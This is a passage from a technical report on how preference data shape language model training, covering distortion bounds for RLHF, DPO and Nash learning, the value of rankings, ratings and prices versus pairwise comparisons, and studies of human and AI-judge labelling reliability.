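The logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows, so a strong preference shifts choice probabilities by less than its strength would suggest. Suppose 10.5% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.05. At $\kappa=4.6$, the minority chooses A over another response 99% of the time, 49 percentage points above an even split, and the majority chooses it 44.3% of the time, 5.7 points below. The minority's preference is 20 times as strong as the majority's but moves the choice probability only about 9 times as far. Overall, A and every other response each win half of their comparisons, as if everyone were indifferent, even though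 A has an average utility of 0.105 and the others have 0.045.

No method can find A from one anonymous comparison per user, even with infinitely many users. By taking the majority's utility closer to zero, Gölz and colleagues prove that every method has a worst-case distortion of at least

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

when there are many possible responses. This is about 2.34 at $\kappa=4.6$. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also proves that developers can't learn the average reward from anonymous preferences when users differ. Halpern and colleagues trace the problem to the curve: win rates would reveal average utility reliably only if choice probability rose in a straight line with the reward gap.

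Noise still helps in this setting. When choices are perfectly consistent, the worst-case distortion grows with the number of responses, whereas this bound depends only on $\kappa$. As $\kappa$ rises, choices become more consistent and carry less information about magnitude, so the bound increases.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion. It trains a model whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other model within the allowed distance of the reference model. It works with win rates directly and fits no reward. The proof places straight lines above and below the logistic curve. The upper line gives

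$$P(x\text{ beats }y)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\kappa\big(L\,\bar u(x)-\ell\,\bar u(y)\big),$$

where $\bar u$ is average utility, $L=\frac14$ is the slope of the curve at zero, and $\ell=(\sigma(\kappa)-\frac12)/\kappa$ is its average slope from 0 to $\kappa$. The inequality also holds for averages over two models' responses. Since the Nash model wins at least half the time against the model with the highest average utility, the right-hand side can't be negative. The Nash model's average utility is therefore at least $\ell/L$ of the best, which is $1/2.34$ at $\kappa=4.6$.

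| Method | Worst-case distortion with no limit on distance from the reference model | Worst-case distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about $\kappa/2$ | At least about $\kappa/2$ |
| Nash learning | About $\kappa/2$ | About $\kappa/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | Between about $\kappa$ and a multiple of $\kappa^2$ | At least exponential in $\kappa$ |

The entries describe growth for large $\kappa$. At $\kappa=4.6$, the exact upper bound for RLHF without a limit is about 5.5.

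The exponential result depends on annotators comparing responses that the trained model can't readily produce. In an example with $\kappa=10$ and three responses, C appears in almost every comparison. One user in 5,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. Against C, B wins about 2.5 comparisons in 10,000 and A wins about 2.2, so B gets a slightly higher reward. If the reference model almost never produces C, the limit on distance from that model leaves a choice between A and B. RLHF then moves towards B, although A's average utility is 500 times as high.

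RLHF can do even worse when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion then has no upper limit for any given $\kappa$. They leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the reference model, a condition that would rule out the mismatch in this example.

### What rankings of three responses add

The proof that every method fails assumes that each user makes only one comparison. A second comparison from the same user, or a ranking of three responses, shows which preferences occur together. Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between A, B and C and ranks them at random. In another population, half strongly prefer A to B and B to C, and the other half have the opposite preferences. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, but the indifferent population produces all six rankings equally often,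 while the divided one produces almost only ABC and CBA. Asking each person for the best of the three would also distinguish the populations, because about a third of the indifferent population would choose B and almost nobody in the divided one would.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) develop this idea for language model training in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, and describe ternary preferences as a necessity in their subtitle. As Halpern and colleagues summarise the result, one binary comparison per annotator can't distinguish universal indifference from an even split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per annotator can identify the whole distribution of preference types if rewards are linear in known features and some further conditions hold. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) finds a similar limit in the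 probit model, which uses normally distributed utilities. Pairwise choices can't reveal how the utilities of different responses are correlated, so the paper studies choices of the best of three responses.

This information matters most to a developer who cares about more than the average. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to every user with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but an objective that multiplies users' utilities favours the first response. To apply that objective, the developer has to know whether users who are evenly split between two responses disagree strongly.

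An even split may also arise because the labelling form allows only two answers. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences between people from ties that such a form forces annotators to break. Anonymous binary labels can't show which of these caused a split, but letting annotators report ties could. Halpern and colleagues add that how long an annotator takes to choose can carry some information about preference strength, without extra effort from the annotator.

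Ranking three answers at a time doesn't solve Whitfill and Slocum's problem, however. If Anna and Ben always choose consistently, they would give the same ranking as each other for any three medical answers and for any three history answers. Their rankings still wouldn't show how much each of them cares about medicine compared with history.

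## When a noisy score is worth more than a clean comparison

Most proofs in the previous section allow unlimited labels, so they show what a developer can never learn from orderings. In practice, developers have limited budgets and their annotators' scores are noisy. A noisy score may reveal less about a response's reward than an accurate comparison, even though the score can take more values.

In the crowdsourcing experiments in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), people's direct comparisons of two items usually contained fewer errors than comparisons computed from other people's scores. One argument suggests that scores must be at least as good, because checking which of two scores is higher can't add information, by a basic result in information theory called the data processing inequality. Shah, Parekh and colleagues reply that the inequality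 covers only comparisons computed from the scores, and people who compare two items directly need not score each one first.

### Equal rates, different constants

Shah and colleagues analyse the choice between scores and comparisons with a simple model in which each of $k$ items has a true quality between $-B$ and $B$. A score is the item's quality plus normally distributed noise with variance $v_s$. A comparison follows Thurstone's model, which is like Bradley–Terry but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. Thurstone's model adds noise with variance $v_c$ to the difference between two items' qualities and records only the sign of the result. The developer collects $n$ labels and divides them equally among the items for scores, or among the pairs for comparisons.

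For each kind of label, they ask how accurate the best possible estimator is when the true qualities are the least favourable for it. The answer, called the minimax risk, is an average squared error per item:

$$\text{scores:}\quad \frac{k\,v_s}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{comparisons:}\quad \text{between } 0.0008\,h\,\frac{k\,v_c}{n}\ \text{ and }\ \frac{5}{h^2}\,\frac{k\,v_c}{n}.$$

Here $h=\Phi(1-\Phi)$, where $\Phi$ is the probability that an annotator correctly orders two items at opposite ends of the quality range. With 10 items and 1,000 scores, for example, each item receives 100 scores and the error is $v_s/100$.

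Once $n$ is large enough for the theorem to apply, both errors are proportional to $k/n$, so a larger budget doesn't change which kind of label is better. The choice depends only on the two noise levels and the range of qualities. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove similar bounds for a wider class of models that includes Bradley–Terry. They also find that asking for the best of several items, rather than the better of two, changes the constants but not the rate.

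The constants in the bounds leave a wide range of $v_s$ where neither comparisons nor scores are guaranteed to win. If $B$ and $v_c$ both equal 1, then $h$ is 0.022, and comparisons are guaranteed to win only when $v_s$ is above about 10,000, while scores are guaranteed to win only when it is below 0.00002. Even when all the qualities are almost equal, which makes $h$ as large as possible, the limits are 80 and 0.0002. The 2014 paper warns that the bounds are loosest when the noise is small relative to the differences in quality, and the 2015 paper leaves the exact boundary to future work.

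The true boundary is probably much closer to equal noise. In the 2015 paper's simulations, with $B$ and $v_c$ again equal to 1, the error from comparisons was at most about 9 times $k/n$, while the upper bound was 10,000 times $k/n$. For many items of nearly equal quality, the standard large-sample formula gives an error of about 0.8 times $k v_c/n$, so comparisons would win if $v_s$ were more than 0.8 times $v_c$. If people compared two items by silently scoring both and subtracting, $v_c$ would be twice $v_s$ and scores would win. Comparisons can win only if people judge a difference more precisely than they would by subtracting two scores.

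Shah and colleagues suggest collecting a few scores and a few comparisons on items with known answers, then using the measured noise to choose between the two kinds of label. This is practical for estimating distances between cities, but few prompts have responses with known rewards. The theorems also assume that the comparisons connect all the items, so they apply to one prompt at a time unless a reward model pools the prompts.

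The error from scores doesn't depend on $B$, which sets the range of qualities, but the error from comparisons has no upper limit if $B$ can be arbitrarily large, because annotators would then choose some items almost every time. For Bradley–Terry with unit noise, the constant in the 2014 upper bound rises from about 124 at $B=1$ to about 225,000 at $B=3$.

### What one label reveals about a reward gap

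A calculation for a single pair, original to this report, shows where this dependence comes from. It uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely a label determines an unknown number. With many labels, the variance of the best estimate is about one divided by their total information.

The information in a label is the squared rate at which its expected value changes with the unknown number, divided by the label's variance. Let $d$ be the true reward gap and $p=\sigma(d)$ the probability of choosing the better response under Bradley–Terry. The slope of the logistic curve is $p(1-p)$, and the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is also $p(1-p)$, so one comparison carries information

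$$\frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)}=p(1-p).$$

Now suppose an annotator reports a strength label that equals $d$ on average and has variance $s^2$. Its expected value rises by 1 when $d$ rises by 1, so it carries information $1/s^2$ about $d$. The label is more informative than the comparison when $s^2$ is below $1/[p(1-p)]$.

| True reward gap | Better response chosen | Information in one comparison | Strength label estimates the gap better if $s^2$ is below | Strength label identifies the winner more often if $s^2$ is below |
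|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 | No winner |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 22 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 405 | 4.6 |

Strength labels help most when annotators almost all choose the same response. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the gap between two responses with a standard error of 0.5, and strength labels have a variance of 9. The developer needs 36 strength labels whatever the gap, but the number of comparisons needed rises from 16 at a gap of 0 to 89 at a gap of 3 and about 1,600 at a gap of 6. The two are equally informative at a gap of 1.9, where annotators choose the better response 87% of the time.

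If a strength label costs three times as much as a comparison, its variance must be a third as large to give the same value for money. The variance thresholds for estimating the gap then fall to 1.3 at a gap of 0, 7.4 at a gap of 3 and 135 at a gap of 6. A developer who subtracts one score from another also has to count the noise in both. If the errors are independent and each score has a variance of 5, the difference has a variance of 10.

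The last column of the table is less favourable to strength labels. It is based on how often the reported number has the correct sign, assuming normally distributed errors. At a gap of 6, a strength label with a variance of 405 is as informative about the size of the gap as a comparison, but it identifies the better response only 62% of the time, while the comparison does so 99.8% of the time. To match that accuracy, the label's variance would have to be 4.6. So even for large gaps, a developer who needs only the order should usually prefer comparisons unless the strength labels are fairly precise. The thresholds in the hundreds matter only to a developer who needs to know how large the gap is, for example to weigh a medical correction against several spelling corrections.

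Responses of intermediate quality can make comparisons more informative. Suppose a developer wants to measure a gap of 6 between two responses, and two other responses to the same prompt divide it into three steps of 2. Comparing each response with the next and adding the three estimated gaps gives a variance of about $86/n$ for $n$ comparisons in total, whereas comparing the two extremes directly gives $405/n$. But the developer has to find these intermediate responses, and annotators have to read them.

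### Bias does not average out

The calculation so far assumes that strength labels are correct on average. If they exceed the true gap by a constant $b$, the mean squared error of the average of $n$ labels is

$$b^2+\frac{s^2}{n}.$$

With $b=1$ and $s^2=4$, the error is 2 after 4 labels, 1.04 after 100 and 1.0004 after 10,000. It never falls below 1, because more labels average out the noise but not the bias. Comparisons have no such limit if the Bradley–Terry formula is correct. At a gap of 3 they become more accurate than these biased labels after about 18 labels of each kind, and at a gap of 6 after about 400. The figure of 400 is optimistic, because 400 comparisons at that gap contain only one upset on average. In 37% of such datasets there would be no upsets, which would make the fitted gap infinite.

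Shah and colleagues' conclusion that the budget doesn't matter therefore depends on unbiased scores. If the scores are biased, they can be the better choice on a small budget, and comparisons can be better on a large one. Some biases cancel, since an annotator who adds one point to every score doesn't change the gap between ratings. But an annotator who exaggerates every gap by half turns a gap of 6 into 9.

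Gaps estimated from comparisons also have a systematic error if the assumed curve is wrong. Suppose choices follow a normal curve, but the analysis uses a logistic curve with the same slope at zero. When 75% of people choose a response, the normal curve implies a gap of 1.08 and the logistic curve 1.10, so the mistake hardly matters. When 99% choose it, the gaps are 3.7 and 4.6. Collecting more comparisons would estimate the 99% more precisely but would not remove the error of 0.9. Comparisons are least informative, and depend most on the choice of formula, for the pairs with the largest gaps.

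### Guarantees for training with ratings

Viano and colleagues derive similar results for whole language models. They begin with a known guarantee for DPO. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained model falls short of the best available one by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{C\,E_{\text{DPO}}},\qquad E_{\text{DPO}}=\frac{c\,R^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

The shortfall is measured on the RLHF objective. $N$ is the number of preference pairs, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training can choose from, and $c$ is a constant. Rewards are non-negative, and $R$ is the largest possible reward. $C$ is large if some available model often produces responses that were rare in the training data.

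The factor $e^{4R}$ makes the guarantee very sensitive to the reward range. Raising $R$ from 3 to 6 multiplies the number of pairs needed for the same guarantee by about 650,000. The growth is exponential because the logistic curve flattens at large reward gaps. Dividing an error in a choice probability by the slope of the curve gives the error in the reward gap. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the probability therefore becomes an error of 0.004 in the reward gap when the gap is 0, and 0.4 when the gap is 6. For a large gap $d$, the slope is close to $e^{-d}$, so each extra unit of gap multiplies the error by about 2.7. This rough argument doesn't determine the exponent in the guarantee, and the multiplier of 4 may partly reflect the method of proof.

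Ratings avoid the division by this slope because they measure the gap directly. For Rating DPO, which subtracts a multiple of the rating gap inside the DPO loss, Viano and colleagues replace $E_{\text{DPO}}$ in the guarantee with

$$\min\{E_{\text{DPO}},\,E_{\text{rating}}\},$$

where $E_{\text{rating}}$ is the average squared difference between the rating gap and the true reward gap. If the ratings are accurate, the exponential factor disappears from the guarantee. If they are poor, the guarantee is still as good as DPO's, apart from constants.

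$E_{\text{rating}}$ doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, so it acts like the constant bias in the calculation above. Suppose it equals 1, and $E_{\text{DPO}}$ equals 10 with 10,000 pairs. The ratings then give the better bound. With 100,000 pairs the two errors are equal, and with a million pairs $E_{\text{DPO}}$ is 0.1, so the ratings no longer improve the guarantee. By this theorem, ratings help most when comparisons are scarce or the reward range is wide.

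The guarantee makes no assumption about the shape of the rating errors and doesn't require them to average out to zero. It does assume that the developer sets the confidence parameter from Rating DPO's loss to

$$\beta_1=\beta\,\frac{E_{\text{rating}}}{E_{\text{DPO}}}.$$

In the example, $\beta_1$ should be $0.1\beta$ with 10,000 pairs and $10\beta$ with a million. The theorem shows that a safe setting exists, but developers have to look for it by experiment. They can't calculate either error, because one depends on the true reward gaps and the other contains an unknown constant. The guarantee doesn't apply if they trust bad ratings too much.

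The comparison with DPO is also less direct because the theorem measures the shortfall under a penalty weight of $\beta\beta_1/(\beta+\beta_1)$ instead of $\beta$. With 10,000 pairs in the example, this weight is one eleventh of $\beta$, so the guarantee applies to a model that may move much further from the reference model than DPO would allow.

ML-RDPO, which adds a squared error on the rating gap to the DPO loss, has a different guarantee. Up to constants and some logarithmic factors, its shortfall is at most

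$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,\min\{R^2e^{R},\;R^2+V\}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the rating gaps. Raising $R$ from 3 to 6 multiplies the first term in the minimum by 80. With $V=1$, it multiplies the second by only 3.7. If we ignore the hidden constants, the ratings improve the bound when $V$ is below about 170 at $R=3$ and about 14,500 at $R=6$. As in the calculation for a single pair, the tolerable noise rises roughly exponentially with the gap. Viano and colleagues note that the same proof gives distilled DPO, which uses ratings alone, a bound with $R^2+V$. The faster rate therefore comes from the ratings, and the choices serve as insurance against very noisy ones.

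The noise in this bound averages out as $N$ grows, unlike Rating DPO's $E_{\text{rating}}$. But the theorem assumes that each rating gap is normally distributed around the true reward gap and that its error is independent of the noise in the choice. Neither assumption allows for a rater who consistently exaggerates.

ML-RDPO's choice term can correct only part of such a bias. Suppose the true gap is 3, the ratings average 4, and the developer has unlimited labels of both kinds. Minimising the ML-RDPO loss gives a gap of 3.97 with $V=1$, 3.75 with $V=10$ and 3.19 with $V=100$. At a gap of 3, the choices are so consistent that they pull the estimate only weakly towards the true value, so the developer has to give the ratings very little weight for the choices to correct most of the bias.

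These guarantees are all upper bounds, so a larger bound for DPO doesn't prove that DPO needs exponentially more data in practice. Viano and colleagues report only a conjecture that the exponential factor is unavoidable when a developer trains on a fixed set of comparisons. They also cite work by Chen and colleagues in which generating new responses during training reduces the factor to a lower-order term, which matters less as the data grows.

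### What graded labels gain

Developers may be able to reduce noise without asking for numerical strengths. Liu and colleagues use grades to represent the share of people who would prefer a response. They prove that graded labels make overfitting no more likely than binary labels do, provided both kinds average to the true share.

They measure overfitting with Rademacher complexity. Each training example gets a random plus or minus sign, and the complexity is how closely the losses of the best-matching reward model follow those signs. If some model can match random signs closely, the available models can fit noise, and training results are a poorer guide to performance on new data. The theorem guarantees that the complexity is no higher with graded labels than with binary labels, but it doesn't give the size of any reduction.

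The proof uses the fact that adding random noise can turn a graded label into a binary one. In the earlier example, 60% of the labels were "better" and 40% were "same". Replacing every "same" with a coin toss adds only noise and gives a binary label that favours the first response 80% of the time. With the answers coded as 1, 0.5 and 0, the variance is 0.06 for the three-grade label and 0.16 for the binary one. With five equally spaced grades, it could be as low as 0.01.

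Liu and colleagues tested the theorem with labels simulated by a large reward model, so the averages were correct by construction. Reward models built on a small Llama model scored 76.7% on an unfamiliar benchmark with binary labels, 80.2% with three grades and 81.0% with five. On data like the training set, accuracy rose only from 93.3% to 93.7%. The experiment supports the theorem where its assumption holds, but human annotators may not know what share of people would agree with them.

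Binary and graded labels that satisfy the assumption also have the same expected loss for every reward model. With unlimited data they lead to the same result, so grades only help training reach it sooner. Grades help less than strength labels on nearly unanimous pairs. At a gap of 6, adding a third grade raises the information in each label from about 0.0025 to 0.005, whereas an unbiased strength label with a variance of 4 carries 0.25.

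### When ranks are easier to learn than scores

The size of a reward gap can make learning harder when the developer mainly wants the order of the responses. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, tested this with synthetic data. They used 16 items as both prompts and responses, and a fixed neural network gave each response a true score between −1 and 1 for each prompt. They made a second set of scores by ranking the responses to each prompt and spacing their scores evenly, which kept the order but put the scores of any two responses at least 0.125 apart.

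For each set of scores, they generated binary comparisons from the Bradley–Terry model, trained a network on them, and measured how many pairs it ordered correctly. Over five random seeds, the rank-based scores led to substantially higher accuracy when there were few comparisons. The advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew, and it was largest for pairs with the closest original scores.

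A simple condition explains this result. If the error in an estimated gap is smaller than the true gap, the estimate has the correct sign. Pukdee and colleagues turn the condition into a bound which holds with high probability and for every threshold $t>0$:

$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;P(|\text{true gap}|\ge t)-\frac{D\,K}{t^2\lambda}.$$

Here $D$ is a constant. $K$ measures the difficulty of the learning problem and falls as the number of comparisons grows. $\lambda$ measures how well the comparisons connect the responses on which the developer will test the model. Spreading close responses apart allows a larger $t$ without reducing the first term, and the larger $t$ shrinks the second term.

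At a true gap of 0.01, a developer would need about 108,000 comparisons of one pair for the majority to pick the better response 95% of the time. At a gap of 0.125, about 700 would be enough. Ranking a close pair reliably therefore takes many labels, even though the difference may hardly matter.

The network learned both sets of scores from binary comparisons, so the experiment doesn't compare ordinal with cardinal labels. Changing the scores also changed the simulated choices. A pair that had been almost tied became easier to judge, so its labels became more consistent. Spacing the rewards by rank wouldn't make human annotators more consistent. The ranks also spread over almost the whole range from −1 to 1, which the original scores don't necessarily do, so part of the improvement may come from larger gaps overall. Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how to enlarge the gaps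 in practice, since the true scores are unknown.

Wide gaps aren't sufficient either. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts. HH-RLHF, which has many safety-related comparisons, had an average gap of 10.8, and the model trained on it was 74.0% accurate. SHP, which has preferences from Reddit, had a smaller average gap of 8.8, but its model was 78.4% accurate. SHP's comparisons were better connected to the test prompts, with a $\lambda$ more than four times as high. Training on UltraFeedback itself, which had the widest gaps and fairly high connectivity, gave the highest accuracy, 82.2%.

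Spacing rewards by rank also discards the information that strength labels would provide. With two responses per prompt, the rewards for the two medical answers are as far apart as those for the two spellings.

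## Studies of people asked to compare, rate or price responses

The calculations in the previous section took the noise and cost of each kind of label as given. Several researchers have measured both by giving people the same items and changing only the form of the question. People usually order items more accurately by comparing them than by scoring them, but the advantage varies greatly from task to task.

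### Comparing and scoring the same items

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In each experiment, they randomly assigned 100 participants either to give a number for every item or to choose the item with the higher number from each pair. Participants earned 20 cents either way.

To compare accuracy, Shah and colleagues turned the scores into orderings by checking which of two consecutive scores was higher, counting a tie as half an error. Five tasks had known answers. The search-result and advertising-tagline tasks did not, so their "error" is how often participants' orderings disagreed with one another.

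| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
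| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring on every task. Scores for the distances put them in order only slightly better than chance. The difference in errors was smallest for the taglines, the task most like judging a model's responses, because it asks for an opinion about a piece of text. Scoring took 3.6 times as long as comparing for the distances but only 1.4 times as long for the taglines. These times cover a whole task, and comparing may have needed fewer answers, so they don't give the time per label.

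Someone can know that New York is farther from Los Angeles than from Chicago without knowing either distance. Asking for the distances in miles adds errors that a direct comparison avoids, and converting the answers into an ordering can't remove them. Assuming normally distributed errors and equally difficult pairs, the noise in the difference between two distance estimates had about nine times the standard deviation of the noise in a direct comparison. For age estimates, the ratio was only 1.2.

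A score can still be useful despite its errors, because it contains information about magnitude. To test this, Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five participants from each group, estimated the true values from their answers, and rescaled the estimates to run from −1 to 1. For the distances, the average squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For the spelling mistakes, it was 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with scores, so the two methods estimated magnitudes about equally well. Comparisons gave a better ranking on both tasks.

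Model responses usually take longer to judge than taglines. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, had annotators rate Korean answers from 1 to 5 and justify each score, using a scoring guide and a reference answer. Each rating took about 150 seconds on average. Two annotators' ratings of the same answer were within one point of each other in 84% of cases, compared with the 52% expected if both chose scores at random.

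### How stable ratings are

Ratings also vary because the same person rates the same item differently on different occasions. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked workers to rate how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were, from −4 to 4. Workers saw 180 terms twice, between a few minutes and a few days apart. They changed their rating 37% of the time, and those changes averaged 1.27 points. Changes were more common after longer intervals. A one-point change can create or remove a gap between the ratings of two similar responses.

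Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared these ratings with best–worst scaling, in which a worker sees four terms and picks the most positive and the most negative. These two picks order five of the six possible pairs, all except the pair of middle terms. A term's score is the percentage of times workers picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative. The method turns ordinal labels into numbers, but the numbers come from choice frequencies, as they do under Bradley–Terry.

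To measure reliability, they split the annotations into random halves, calculated scores from each half and correlated the two rankings. With about 32,000 annotations in each half, the correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The difference was much larger for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", with correlations of 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

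Best–worst scaling needed only 30% as many annotations as ratings to reach a correlation of 0.95, but each of its annotations covers four terms. To reach that correlation, workers considered each term 12 times under best–worst scaling and 10 times under ratings, so the reduction comes entirely from counting four terms as one annotation. That may be reasonable for single words, which take almost no time to read, but with four long responses, reading time could cancel most of the advantage. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure the mental effort each method requires.

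### When ratings and rankings disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether ratings and rankings of the same responses lead to the same preferences. Alpaca-7B, an early open model, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. Annotators either rated one response from 1 to 7 or chose the better of two, with "equal" as a third option. The researchers then inferred a preference from each pair of ratings and checked it against the direct choice, for 500 comparisons judged by people and 42,000 judged by GPT-3.5.

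The two forms gave different verdicts in 59.4% of the human comparisons and 58% of the GPT-3.5 comparisons. These figures come from the paper's tables; its introduction gives them the other way round. Most mismatches involved a tie:

| Verdicts from ratings and rankings | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| "Equal" in one form, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
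| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

When neither the ratings nor the rankings gave a tie, they favoured opposite responses 34% of the time for people and 38% of the time for GPT-3.5. Overall agreement was also close to chance. Unrelated ratings and rankings with the same proportions of ties and wins would have matched in 33% of the human comparisons and 38% of the GPT-3.5 ones.

Different people gave the ratings and the rankings, so the form of the question may explain less of the human mismatch than these numbers suggest. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one person's ranking matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one of the two labels was "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the ratings against the rankings by the same rule gives 63.1%, so people using different forms agreed about as well as people using the same one. The comparison is imperfect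 because each label behind the 63.1% combines three people's answers, which should make those labels more stable.

GPT-3.5 supplied both the ratings and the rankings, so differences between people can't explain the mismatches between them. It rated most responses 5 or 6, which left 57.4% of pairs with tied ratings. For the rankings, the researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded "equal" if the model's choice changed, so some ties in the rankings reflect sensitivity to order. In a smaller test, GPT-4 gave inconsistent labels in 50% of comparisons.

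Rating gaps were larger on pairs where ratings and comparisons agreed, which suggests that many mismatches involved responses of similar quality. The form of the question also seems to change what people pay attention to. In one example, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them separately marked the denser one down for being dense and for not following the instructions. Seeing the alternative may affect people's judgements more than giving a number does. When Bansal and colleagues collected 1-to-7 scores for two responses shown together, the resulting preferences disagreed with those from separate ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons.

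The form of evaluation also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to a new instruction, and people judged that response against one from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. When people compared the responses directly, selection by the rankings-trained model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the ratings-trained model. When people rated the responses separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, which put the ratings-trained model slightly ahead. The pattern was the same when GPT-3.5 was the judge, and when the researchers converted the ratings into choices before training. An experiment that evaluates models only by comparison may therefore understate the value of training on ratings.

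### Scores from AI judges

Many rating gaps now come from AI judges, which are language models prompted to score or compare responses. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score several responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from recognising that some prompts had better responses than others. A rating gap compares two responses to one prompt, so the lower correlation is the relevant one.

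Landesberg then had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses, both by scoring each response separately and by comparing the two directly. The separate scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, and the direct comparisons tied on 3.9%. Choosing the response with the higher separate score achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones, while choosing by direct comparison achieved 61%. On 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied but the reference scores differed. When GPT-5 compared these pairs directly, it named a winner in nearly all of them and was right 78.5% of the time. A judge can therefore give two responses the same score and still be able to tell which is better. When GPT-5 had to choose among four responses with a limited number of comparisons, direct comparison did not do better in every test.

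In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found a case where scoring responses separately works better than comparing them directly. They took pairs of responses that four open models had already judged, and rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, verbose or flattering. This flipped the judges' preferences in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when they scored the responses separately. In another test, both responses followed all the formatting instructions, the only criterion the judges were supposed to use, so they were equally good. The judges tied 85% to 93% of these pairs when scoring separately and 2% to 7% when comparing directly.

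These results fit with Landesberg's if direct comparison makes a judge more sensitive to every difference, whether or not it matters. That sensitivity helps when one response is better but hurts when the responses differ only in style. It can also lead a judge to pick a winner between responses it rates almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored each response separately on a ten-point scale, and the average gap between paired responses was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. The models still picked winners when they compared the responses directly, but on many questions with almost no score gap, the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison. A small rating gap may therefore help developers find pairs with unreliable binary labels.

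A finer scale could reduce tied scores. *TrustJudge* (2025) finds that a response sometimes wins a direct comparison against one that scored higher when the two were rated separately. It also finds that direct comparisons can form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle. The paper proposes scales of up to 100 points and an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If a judge assigns a probability of 60% to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the result is 4.4. The averaging may matter more than the scale, since GPT-5 used only about 20 values on Landesberg's 100-point scale.

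A judge's stated confidence seems to be a poor substitute for preference strength. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested how well AI judges compare passages by relevance to a search query. The judges were almost equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong. On about 75% of tied pairs, a judge chose a different passage when the order was swapped, with confidence above 0.95 both times. A training loss that used this confidence as preference strength would give these contradictory labels a large weight.

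### Asking for a price

In Whitfill and Slocum's protocol, an annotator picks the better of two responses, then enters the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Because the annotator sees both responses, the price measures the gap between them directly, without subtracting one noisy score from another.

Five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labelling experience, priced more than 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH dataset of helpful and harmless responses. They earned about \$15 an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with one another. They reported that adding a price made each label take roughly 6–10% longer, a figure Whitfill and Slocum describe as anecdotal.

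The estimate is much lower than the extra time in the crowdsourcing experiments, but annotators in those experiments scored responses instead of comparing them, whereas here they add a price after reading and comparing the responses. If the estimate is right, a price doesn't have to be very accurate to justify its cost. A developer could spend the same money on 10% more comparisons. At a reward gap of 1, each comparison provides 0.20 units of Fisher information, as calculated in the previous section, so the extra comparisons would add 0.02 per label. An unbiased price with independent errors would add more than that if its variance were below about 50, in squared units of the reward gap. But errors in prices and choices are not fully independent, since an annotator who picks the worse response also prices the wrong improvement.

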